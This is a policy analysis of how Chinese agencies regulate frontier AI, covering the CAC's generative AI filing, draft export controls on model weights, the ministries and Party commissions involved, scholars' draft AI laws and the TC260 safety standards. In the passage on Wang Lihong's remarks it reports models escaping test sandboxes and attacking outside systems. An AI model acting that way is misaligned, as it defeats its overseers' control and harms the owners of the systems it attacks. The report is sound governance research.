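By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing, and another 955 applications or features had completed the lighter registration, according to the CAC's notice. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 filings at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 a year later. That makes 446 new filings in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

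ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures do not show how many models or developers China has. One company can file several services, and many services may come from firms that adapted somebody else's model. The filings do include well-known products such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The figures are better evidence that the CAC runs a routine procedure on a large scale. It completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, or more than two a day, which leaves little time for a long investigation of each model unless there are many reviewers or they concentrate on a few models.

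If the laws cited in the 2023 measures set no penalty for a breach, authorities can warn or publicly criticize the provider and order it to correct the breach. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. The measures also allow authorities to inspect a service and require its provider to explain the sources and scale of its training data and how its algorithms work.

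Visible enforcement has focused on the content users see. For example, *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that cyberspace offices cracked down on unlabeled AI-generated false information in February 2026. The crackdown shows that the CAC enforces its content rules, but it is not evidence of whether the agency would stop a model for a dangerous capability.

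The CAC's power over products is clearer in two cases where companies changed their plans before new rules took effect, without any published penalty. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the generative AI rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In early July 2026, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both took agent features offline, and users complained that the companies had treated everybody alike, according to a news item linked from *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (祝, 2026). The South China Morning Post connected the removals with the measures on human-like AI, due to take effect on 15 July.

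Neither case involved a frontier risk, but together they suggest that developers would respond quickly to a CAC demand about one, as long as the demand applied to a product they wanted to offer in China.

### Where the filing requirement ends

Article 2 limits the 2023 measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. For a frontier developer, this has the following results:

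| What the developer does | What it needs from the CAC |
|---|---|
| Opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, using its own model | A filing |
| Downloads another company's open-weight model, hosts it and opens a chatbot to the Chinese public | A filing |
| Offers the Chinese public an app that calls a model already filed | A local registration |
| Sells a closed service to a few business customers | It depends on the product and on how local officials read "the public" |
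| Trains a model and tests it in its own laboratory | Nothing under these measures |
| Lets its staff use the model for their own work | Nothing under these measures |
| Offers the model only outside mainland China | Nothing under these measures |
| Publishes the weights without running a service | Apparently nothing |

A developer can therefore start a training run of any size without the CAC's permission. Article 7 sets duties on training data, such as using lawful sources, but these apply only to providers of services to the public and don't cover what the finished model can do. The nearest thing to an earlier check is an April 2026 rule, led by the industry ministry, that requires companies and research institutes to have ethics committees review certain AI projects before they start.

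Internal use matters for frontier risk because a company often uses its most capable model in-house before releasing it. A model that writes code or runs experiments for researchers may have access to the company's servers and the internet. If it got out of control, it could do harm before the company had begun any filing. Other laws would still apply, including the rules on reporting serious cybersecurity incidents, but the company would not have needed the CAC's clearance to run the model.

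It is less clear whether the 2023 measures cover publishing weights, because they do not mention it and a file that other people download and run is not obviously a service that its developer provides. In an article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and industry figures, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, describe scientific research and the open-sourcing of models as exempt, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Alibaba and DeepSeek benefit from that reading, so they are not neutral. The article nevertheless acknowledges that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and suggests more caution with frontier models.

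The duty to file then falls on whoever in China hosts the model for the public. A person abroad who downloads it and removes its safeguards never deals with the CAC. The large developers also run their own chatbots and have to file those. But the filing is for the service, and part of the service's good behaviour may come from filters and keyword lists that screen questions and answers. A developer does not have to publish these with the weights, and a user who received them could switch them off.

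Another weakness is that a developer may well be able to replace a cleared model with a much more capable one without a new review. ChinaTalk found that the registries record families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry. Few developers refiled in the older deepfake registry when they updated their models in 2022 and 2023. Tech Jacks Solutions says that providers have to update their filings every year, yet the CAC's latest notice records changed details for just one service in September and October 2026, when 133 new services completed a filing.

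The CAC probably has more power than these limits suggest. Almost every leading Chinese developer wants to serve the domestic public and depends on the agency's goodwill, so an informal request about an unreleased model would be hard to refuse. Officials might also use their power to inspect public services as a way to ask how the underlying models were trained. But both approaches work only if officials know what to ask and want the answer. The filing does not require a developer to tell them that it has trained a model with dangerous abilities.

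### The turn towards frontier risk

The CAC's concern with loss of control first appeared in voluntary documents from the standards committee TC260. A September 2024 framework described a future AI that escapes human control, and a second version a year later did so more sharply. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued then that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and was keeping its influence through TC260 instead. The 2026 measures on AI companions have made that judgment partly out of date, but it still holds for frontier risks.

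Readers can easily mistake an expert's opinion of the second framework for the regulator's. The CAC published a commentary on its official website that linked the framework to the long-term survival of humanity. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote it, according to China Daily. The CAC presumably found the argument acceptable, but publishing it placed no duty on any developer.

The legislature's Standing Committee then amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025). The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion, and AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. But it gives future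 rules on AI safety a firmer basis, because a ministry can now cite a law that calls for better oversight.

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner NDRC and the industry ministry MIIT issued a policy on AI agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* reported on 8 May. The policy lists "operational loss of control" among the risks. The phrase appears to mean an agent acting improperly during a task, for instance by deleting files it should have left alone. This is a more everyday danger than an AI permanently escaping human control, although the same safeguards could help against both.

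Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard. Users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say. The policy is also a plan for growth, naming 19 fields of use. It is meant to help the use of agents and similar products pass 70% by 2027, according to 鉅亨網's *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展*.

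The Reuters report in The Standard calls these provisions "rules" that "require" action, which makes them sound stricter than they are. The document's Chinese title calls it "implementation opinions" (实施意见), a type of policy paper that cannot create penalties. A regulator could still cite the opinions when questioning a company, and companies may follow them to stay on good terms with three powerful agencies.

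On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, went further in describing the danger. She listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference for China's cybersecurity week, which Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports in Chinese:

- flaws in the technology itself, such as opaque reasoning and biased training data
- a jump in the abilities of frontier models, including their skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and with it the risk of "extreme loss of control" (极端失控)
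- agents with deep access to a user's computer, which attackers could turn into tools for theft or intrusion
- misuse, including false information, easier entry into ethically sensitive biology and genetics, and falling demand for some kinds of labour
- "technological hegemony", by which she meant export controls and the spread of foreign values through training data, among other things

Under the second heading, she said that models had escaped their sandboxes during safety tests and attacked real systems outside. She named no company, but her description fits an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. According to The Standard, researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got around a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August. A Chinese laboratory could run this kind of test internally without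 a filing, so the CAC's own procedure does not cover the situation that worried her.

She was milder about biology, mentioning breaches of research ethics but not weapons. Under the fifth heading, she accused unnamed countries of publishing false test reports to discredit other countries' AI models. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* also records this accusation. An official who suspects that foreign tests are meant to discredit other countries' models may be slow to act on the findings, even when she recognises the danger.

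Wang's remarks are good evidence that loss of control has entered the CAC's official account of AI risk, as one item among many. But an official's speech cannot bind a company. The legal force of the CAC's rules and statements therefore differs widely:

| Rule or statement | Date | Main subject | Can authorities punish a company that ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Content, data and filing | Yes |
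| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | In force 1 January 2026 | State support for AI and better safety oversight | No, because its commitments fall on the state |
| Policy on agents | May 2026 | Wider use of agents, with "operational loss of control" among the risks | Not by itself |
| Measures on human-like AI | In force 15 July 2026 | Psychological harm and the protection of minors | Yes |
| Wang Lihong's remarks | 1 September 2026 | Five kinds of risk, including "extreme loss of control" | No |

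The CAC can punish companies for breaking its rules on content, data and AI companions, but loss of control of AI appears only in guidance and speeches. This may change for AI agents, because China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on their safety. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first such standard in the world.

The CAC could also use the filing to cover more risks without waiting for a new law. Ng pointed out in 2024 that regulators could ask developers to add risks such as help with biological weapons to the self-assessments they already submit. The procedure now covers products that run on phones. In September 2026 the CAC announced filings for three of them, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). The names of two, YOYO Claw and miclaw, echo OpenClaw, the open-source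 agent that Wang singled out as a security hazard. If the CAC required such products to pass a test for loss of control, a developer whose product failed could not offer it to the Chinese public. The test would still come after training and internal use, and a developer could publish the weights without taking it.

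## Ministries, security services, Party commissions and the legislature

The CAC's filing procedure leaves a developer largely free to train a model, use it in-house and publish its weights. Other parts of the state can influence some of this activity because they control research money, computing infrastructure, company takeovers, policing and exports. Most of these powers exist for economic or security reasons that have little to do with frontier risk, but officials could use several of them to address it.

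### The planner and the industry and science ministries

The NDRC, China's economic planner, affects developers mainly through what it funds and builds. According to Sheehan, it became involved in AI before 2023 by planning computing infrastructure, first through the Eastern Data, Western Compute project and now through an integrated national computing network. It also leads the AI+ plan. Because Chinese developers are short of computing power, the NDRC could in principle influence them by offering it only to companies that test for frontier risks, but Sheehan mentions no such condition.

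The NDRC has also gained influence over data. In 2023, the government created the National Data Administration under it to make data more useful to the economy. This took some authority from the CAC, which had concentrated on regulating data. The new agency's first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a political compromise.

The NDRC's most forceful known intervention in an AI company was over an acquisition. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the commerce ministry examined the purchase, the NDRC then led a security review, and the companies had to undo the deal. The NDRC can therefore overturn one of a company's biggest decisions, even after the company has left China. But the review appears to have been about who would own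 the technology, so a developer that never seeks a foreign buyer may never face such a review.

The industry ministry, MIIT, co-signs the CAC's AI rules and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. The database makes MIIT part of the disclosure system that Z.ai had to consider when it removed its public ledger of flaws.

MIIT's first contact with a new model is through the ethics review under the April 2026 rule. According to Sheehan, the science ministry had led the push for compulsory reviews in sensitive fields, but MIIT took over when officials wrote them into a final regulation. These reviews are limited because the committee is looking at a plan and has no finished model to test. It can ask what the researchers intend to build and which precautions they will take, but it cannot find out whether the model will help somebody make a weapon.

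The science ministry funds major national projects and advises the leadership. It probably wrote most of China's 2017 national AI plan, and its expert committees later published ethics principles that still influence official language. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has had a smaller role in domestic AI rules. Its research grants could draw more scientists into safety work but give it little influence over a company that funds its own models. Its formal power over such a company comes from the export catalogue, which it issues jointly with the commerce ministry.

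### The police and state security

The Ministry of Public Security handles law enforcement in AI regulation. Where a law provides for detention, the ministry's involvement puts a developer's staff at personal risk, which the fines in a CAC rule do not. The ministry also has some say in AI safety standards through its research institute's vice-chair in WG9.

The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities, according to Sheehan. The Standard reports that its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article in September 2026 that named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that such models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure and called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security.

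His article is good evidence that state security takes AI-assisted cyberattacks seriously, but weaker evidence that he wants to restrict Chinese models that could help carry them out. Chinese developers argue that open-weight models help defenders, who can inspect and adapt them, and a minister worried about American attacks might well agree.

The security services could gain a more direct role. In July 2026, officials discussing export limits with AI companies said they could make the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). This would protect company secrets, but it might also discourage employees from telling outsiders about a dangerous test result if the authorities counted the result as part of the technology.

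### The October 2026 export controls

The commerce ministry led the July discussions, which had begun in June, and the NDRC was also involved. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies consulted. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 23 AI technologies among them, six on the banned list and 17 on the restricted list. The bans and licence requirements are still in draft, but the announcement also requires companies to register exports of any listed technology beforehand, and that requirement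 took effect immediately. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the list was still a proposal.

#### Which models the draft covers

If a model meets any one of the draft's three thresholds, the restricted list covers its weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture designs and methods of speeding up training or use.

When the draft appeared, its computing threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered no models. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The threshold of two trillion parameters would have covered four models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

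The two measures diverge because many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. By the usual naming convention, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but activates only 95 billion at a time, or about 4%. Training such a model takes far less computation than training one of the same size that activates every parameter. A developer could still avoid the parameter threshold by building a slightly smaller model.

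The top-ten threshold is the vaguest. The draft accepts rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, in China or abroad, on qualities such as overall performance, number of uses, training efficiency and safety. A model could therefore need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest in the world, so the threshold covers leading technology whether or not it is dangerous.

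Some of the banned items are closer to frontier risk. They include AI that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The draft also bans the export of models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, and of powerful agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence. Models trained on less sensitive "important data" would need a licence, unless such data is at most 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several further conditions, including that the model must not reproduce the data.

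#### Whether the draft reaches open-weight releases

The commerce ministry's published answers on the announcement explain that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. This produces different results for the same model:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | No licence, because the technology stays in China |
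| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Licence required, but automatic |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Licence required, and automatic if the ministry accepts the risk as controllable |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Exports a banned technology | Forbidden |
| Trains a model or offers it only within China | Nothing under these controls |

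The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open weights or academic papers. ChinaTalk points out that this rewards developers who publish their largest models before the rules become final.

The draft therefore covers open-weight releases, but the controls are light. The ministry describes automatic licensing as 即报即出, which roughly means the export can go ahead as soon as the company reports it. A headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), described the controls as "not the end of open weight". The Indian Express opinion article *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* emphasises that the state would gain a veto it promises not to use, and could later narrow or withdraw automatic licensing.

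Even an automatic licence would fill the gap that the CAC's filing leaves around published weights. Judging by the present registration, though, a company would not have to show that it had tested the model for frontier risks. etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the main information that companies must register: the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value.

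The bans could have a stronger effect, because automatic licences can apply only to restricted technologies and nobody can get a licence for a banned one. If a general-purpose model met the description of the banned malicious-code technology, its developer could not lawfully release the weights worldwide. It is uncertain whether such a model would count. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the category may depend partly on whether a system is designed mainly for the sensitive use, and a general chatbot is not. Exporters also have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so a developer with a borderline case has a reason to read the text narrowly.

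It is also unclear whether publishing weights already requires registration. The announcement lists sales of technology, licences for use abroad and transfers of control to foreigners, and lets the ministry add other cases. An open-source licence might count because it permits use abroad. ChinaTalk also notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. On 20 November, it was still unsettled which activities companies must register, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

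#### Who decides, and why

The commerce and science ministries decide together what goes into the catalogue. Comments on the draft went to the commerce ministry's Bureau of Security and Control, and companies register through the ministry's platform. Provincial and central authorities both help approve licences, which could let a province be lenient with a local champion. The CAC did not issue the announcement, though the commerce ministry mentions consulting research institutes, leading companies and the departments responsible for each industry.

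The list goes well beyond the ministry's stated aims of preventing cyberattacks and keeping AI under human control. The Indian Express notes that it includes chip design at 14 nanometres and below, clusters of 10,000 accelerators and ways to combine chips from different makers, none of which seems especially open to misuse. China has also used the catalogue as leverage before. According to The Straits Times, China added algorithms to it in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business.

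ChinaTalk cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping treated the protection of intellectual property as part of national security. If officials think the same way, there may be no clear answer to whether the controls are about safety or competition. For frontier risk, the narrower practical question is whether anyone at the commerce ministry would refuse a release because a model was dangerous. The draft gives officials grounds to do so in the case of cyberattacks, but it doesn't name a laboratory that would test the model.

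The comment period closed on 15 November. The commerce ministry proposed the previous revision on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the two ministries announced the final version on 15 July. At roughly the same pace, the AI controls would become final around the end of April 2027. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* says China may also introduce a system that treats open-weight models differently according to risk.

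### How Party commissions connect the ministries to the leadership

Each ministry that works on AI reports to a Party commission as well as to the State Council. Some government bodies also serve as a commission's office, which prepares its business and passes its decisions to the bureaucracy. The CAC does this for the cyberspace commission under Cai Qi. Since 2023, the science ministry has done the same for the Central Science and Technology Commission, chaired by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party.

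The NDRC has a more personal connection through He Lifeng, a vice premier who used to run it and whose protégé, Zheng Shanjie, runs it now. He Lifeng also heads the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs with Premier Li Qiang as his deputy. Ding also oversees the NDRC as part of his government duties. A disagreement between the NDRC and the CAC could therefore reach several senior leaders by different routes, and outsiders would probably never learn who settled it.

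Claims about these connections have very different foundations:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The science ministry houses the office of the Party's science commission | A publicly announced reorganisation |
| The NDRC signs key AI rules in second place | The published rules |
| The commerce and science ministries jointly control the export catalogue | Published announcements |
| The leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy | What Sheehan has learned; the leadership never announced it |
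| An NDRC vice-chair leads a working group across the government | Something Sheehan heard and could not confirm |
| China's AI safety network, CnAISDA, comes under the NDRC | What several people, including Sheehan, heard privately |
| The commerce ministry led the export talks from June 2026 | Press reports of closed meetings |

The published items establish who has formal authority, but not who prevails when agencies disagree. The NDRC's second place among the signatories, for instance, may simply reflect its general rank. The private accounts are attempts to fill this gap.

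Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 might show where the leadership stands. In it he referred to "loss of control", a worry he had raised in January about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session, where leaders hear from experts. An earlier session, in April 2025, was about AI itself. Its published summary called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI but, as AI Safety in China observed, did not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence. The language has since become more specific. Safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' remarks or get a brief mention, according to Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, who wrote in the same DigiChina forum as Arcesati. In the July speech, Xi gave prominence to AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) and to the need for early warning.

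Words like these matter because officials look to the top for permission. When the commerce ministry explained its export controls three months later, it used the same phrase about inherent and secondary risks and spoke of preventing technology from getting out of control. This overlap suggests how a leader's language can justify a measure that also serves other ends, but it does not prove that the speech caused the controls, since the phrase may have been in official use before July.

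The speech does not show how Xi would choose between safety and growth. He also called for new laws, technical systems to monitor risks and emergency response mechanisms. Based on this, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. But Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in the same speech. If the government refused to let a leading company publish a dangerous model, that would be much better evidence of its priorities than either statement.

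### The legislature and the draft AI laws

A general AI law could give one body the authority that ministries now divide, and set heavier penalties than departmental rules can on their own. Leaders promised to create and improve AI laws after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But they did not commit to a single comprehensive law, and the legislature has moved away from that idea.

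The legislature has changed the wording of its plans for AI legislation. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one group's draft AI law, denies that this means the effort has stalled. She argues that the newer wording favours updating many laws together over rushing out a separate AI law. AI Safety in China reports that legislators could, for example, add rules on driver-assistance systems to the Road Traffic Safety Law. This approach works well for AI in cars or hospitals, where a suitable law already exists, but it suits frontier risk less well because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to a single sector.

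Scholars have also written their own complete drafts of an AI law, including one published in 2024 by a group centred on the China University of Political Science and Law. In AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, Article 7 would require developers, providers and users to take the technical and management measures necessary for safety. In the translation by the American research centre CSET, Article 9 would also require developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision. Both articles set broad duties that apply to all kinds of AI, and neither mentions catastrophe or loss of control.

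The group became more explicit in spring 2026, when it argued in an article on research topics for AI law that more capable AI shifts the danger from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". It listed misuse and loss of control among the extreme risks, and called for safety standards for frontier technology, warning systems, emergency procedures and accountability. The scholars want a legal framework to cover these subjects, but the article is not a new version of their draft.

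The rival draft, the AI Model Law, comes from scholars led by the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Their plan for a fourth version is closer to a set of duties. Concordia AI summarises two of the plan's ten proposed changes that bear on frontier risk. The first would require developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophes that loss of control or a chain of failures might cause. The second would extend these duties to agents. Unlike the CAC's 2023 measures, these duties would apply even before a service reaches the public.

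When Concordia reviewed the plan that spring, the scholars had published only an overview, so it was unclear who would inspect a developer, which test results would count as dangerous, or whether an authority could stop a training run. The two groups increasingly share authors as well as ideas, so their agreement on extreme risk is less independent than it looks. Concordia thinks this agreement makes clauses on extreme risk more likely to appear in a national law, if there is one. The newsletter listed further expert drafts in October 2026, but neither it nor the NDRC's November briefing gave a date for a bill.

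## How a technical standard is written and comes to bind companies

Technical standards supply much of the detail that China's AI regulations leave out. Most of these standards are formally voluntary, but officials who assess products need criteria, and standards committees have often written them.

### The committees and their territories

TC260 matters most for AI safety. Its chair, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). SESEC is a project, partly funded by the European Commission, that follows Chinese standards for European companies and officials. TC260's daily work is done by its secretariat, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to another ministry, MIIT. By April 2026 TC260 had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security and was working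 on over 80 more, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

CESI also helps lead SC42, the AI subcommittee of TC28, the national committee on information technology. More than 400 people attended SC42's December 2025 meeting. The subcommittee mostly measures how well AI works rather than what harm it could do. Its priorities in 2025 included benchmarks for computing power and for evaluating large models, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026).

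MIIT also works through industry standards, and it set up its own AI standards committee at the end of 2024. The China Communications Standards Association, which brings together telecoms operators, equipment makers and research institutes, writes standards for networks and the services that run on them. Sheehan notes that MIIT's subordinate bodies also test and certify products, and that much of this work supports the CAC's rules.

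The standards bodies' remits overlap on AI agents. CESI led the drafting of eight national documents on how agents identify, find and interact with one another (Ma, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*). An industry standard now being drafted covers the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. TC260 also has several agent projects. A company that builds one agent may eventually have to follow all of these standards.

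### The working group on AI safety

Until March 2026, TC260 handled AI safety mainly in a group for emerging technologies that also covered quantum computing. On 20 March it announced a separate group, WG9, and invited organisations to join, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*. WG9's job is to survey existing AI safety standards and trends, propose a system of standards, and write them.

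Concordia AI names its leaders:

| Post | Name | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen (周伯文) | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen (张震) | CNCERT (linked to the CAC) |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai (魏凯) | CAICT (under MIIT) |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao (盛小宝) | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei (侯元伟) | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

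The group first met on 31 March in Zhuhai, during a week of TC260 meetings. By then it had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. Concordia AI has since joined, so its newsletter now covers a committee it belongs to. A second meeting, in Shanghai in May, drew over 350 people from more than 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

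TC260 published its AI priorities for 2026 on 4 April:

- sorting AI applications into classes and grades by security risk
- assessing how mature a company's AI security capabilities are
- human-like interactive services, such as AI companions
- agents
- guardrails, meaning safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within limits
- data security and personal information

At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries explore recognising one another's test results. SESEC's agenda for that week lists 11 standards at various stages, on subjects such as government use of large models, code generation, the detection of synthetic content and the protection of minors. None has weapons or loss of control in its title, though the agent projects could cover part of loss of control.

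WG9 also inherited TC260's January 2025 list of intended AI safety standards, which follows the first version of the committee's risk framework. TC260 has since revised that framework, and Concordia AI expected a new list to be among WG9's first products. Until an updated list appears, Zhou's remark is weak evidence of what WG9 will write.

### From proposal to revision

A national standard normally goes through six stages:

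1. A company, institute or agency proposes a standard to a working group.
2. The Standardization Administration of China, which comes under the market regulator, puts the project on its drafting plan.
3. A lead organisation and its partners write a draft, and the working group discusses it.
4. The committee publishes the draft for comment.
5. Experts review the text, and the market regulator and the Standardization Administration issue it.
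6. The standard takes effect some months later, and the committee revises or replaces it when it goes out of date.

Some proposals come out of research. In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that identified 11 security threats and suggested eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Other proposals compete. In March, TC260's data security group had two proposals with the same title, on labelling network data, one marked "SG Hubei" and the other "CERT". The winner may well get to lead the drafting.

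Revision can be slow. The same data security group was considering a replacement for a 2022 face recognition standard four years after its publication. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

TC260's secretariat can move faster by issuing a practice guide, which a draft guide from January 2026 describes as a technical document that publicises standards and offers practical advice. After the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, TC260 published a draft guide by early April on installing, configuring, using and removing it safely. On 1 July it issued broader guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. A further guide, on how agents interact, was open for comment for only two weeks, from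 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*.

A guide can also be a first draft of a stronger document, such as a national standard. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat published a draft guide on the security of internet-connected cameras, and within weeks a working group had a proposal for a national standard on the same subject.

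### A full example: the generative AI requirements

The standard that matters most to chatbot developers began as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), released on 11 October 2023, two months after the CAC's generative AI measures took effect. TC260 released the finished technical document, numbered TC260-003, on 29 February 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

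TC260 then began turning it into a national standard and released a draft in May 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The whole process took just over two years, but companies had a usable text after less than five months.

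#### The risks and the thresholds

Both versions list the same 31 risks, in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets
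- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and breaches of privacy
- two failures that matter in sensitive uses such as medicine: grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones

A developer has to check its training data and its model's answers against this list. In the 2025 standard, the main thresholds are:

| What the developer checks | Threshold | Where it stands in the standard |
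|---|---|---|
| A source of training data, before and after collection | Reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Main text |
| The model's answers | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Main text |
| Size of the test question bank | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Reference appendix |
| Training data, checked by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type of data, 96% of them clean | Reference appendix |
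| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data, 98% of it clean | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused, in a sample of 300 or more | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused, in a sample of 300 or more | Reference appendix |

The last test discourages developers from making a model refuse all sensitive questions. Its questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot must be able to discuss these acceptably.

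The question bank must contain at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the political content and discrimination groups, and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks. That makes 850 + 280 = 1,130 compulsory questions, three quarters of them on politics and discrimination. The developer can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

The 90% rule applies to the bank as a whole, which matters if the CAC wants to use it for frontier risk. Suppose officials added biological weapons assistance as another risk, with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000. A model that answered those 50 dangerously and the rest safely would score 97.5% and pass. It could fail every question on four such risks and still reach 90%. The refusal test has the same weakness, because 20 questions on one risk would be only 4% of a bank of 500. An average is tolerable when each bad answer does limited harm, but a weapons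 test would need its own threshold, probably close to zero failures. Officials could still object to such a model whatever its average score.

The test is stricter than it looks because the 90% rule counts the model's original output, before any filter or keyword list has changed it. A developer therefore can't rely entirely on outside filters and has to train some restraint into the model. If the developer later publishes the weights, they include that restraint but not the filters.

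#### How the filing makes it binding

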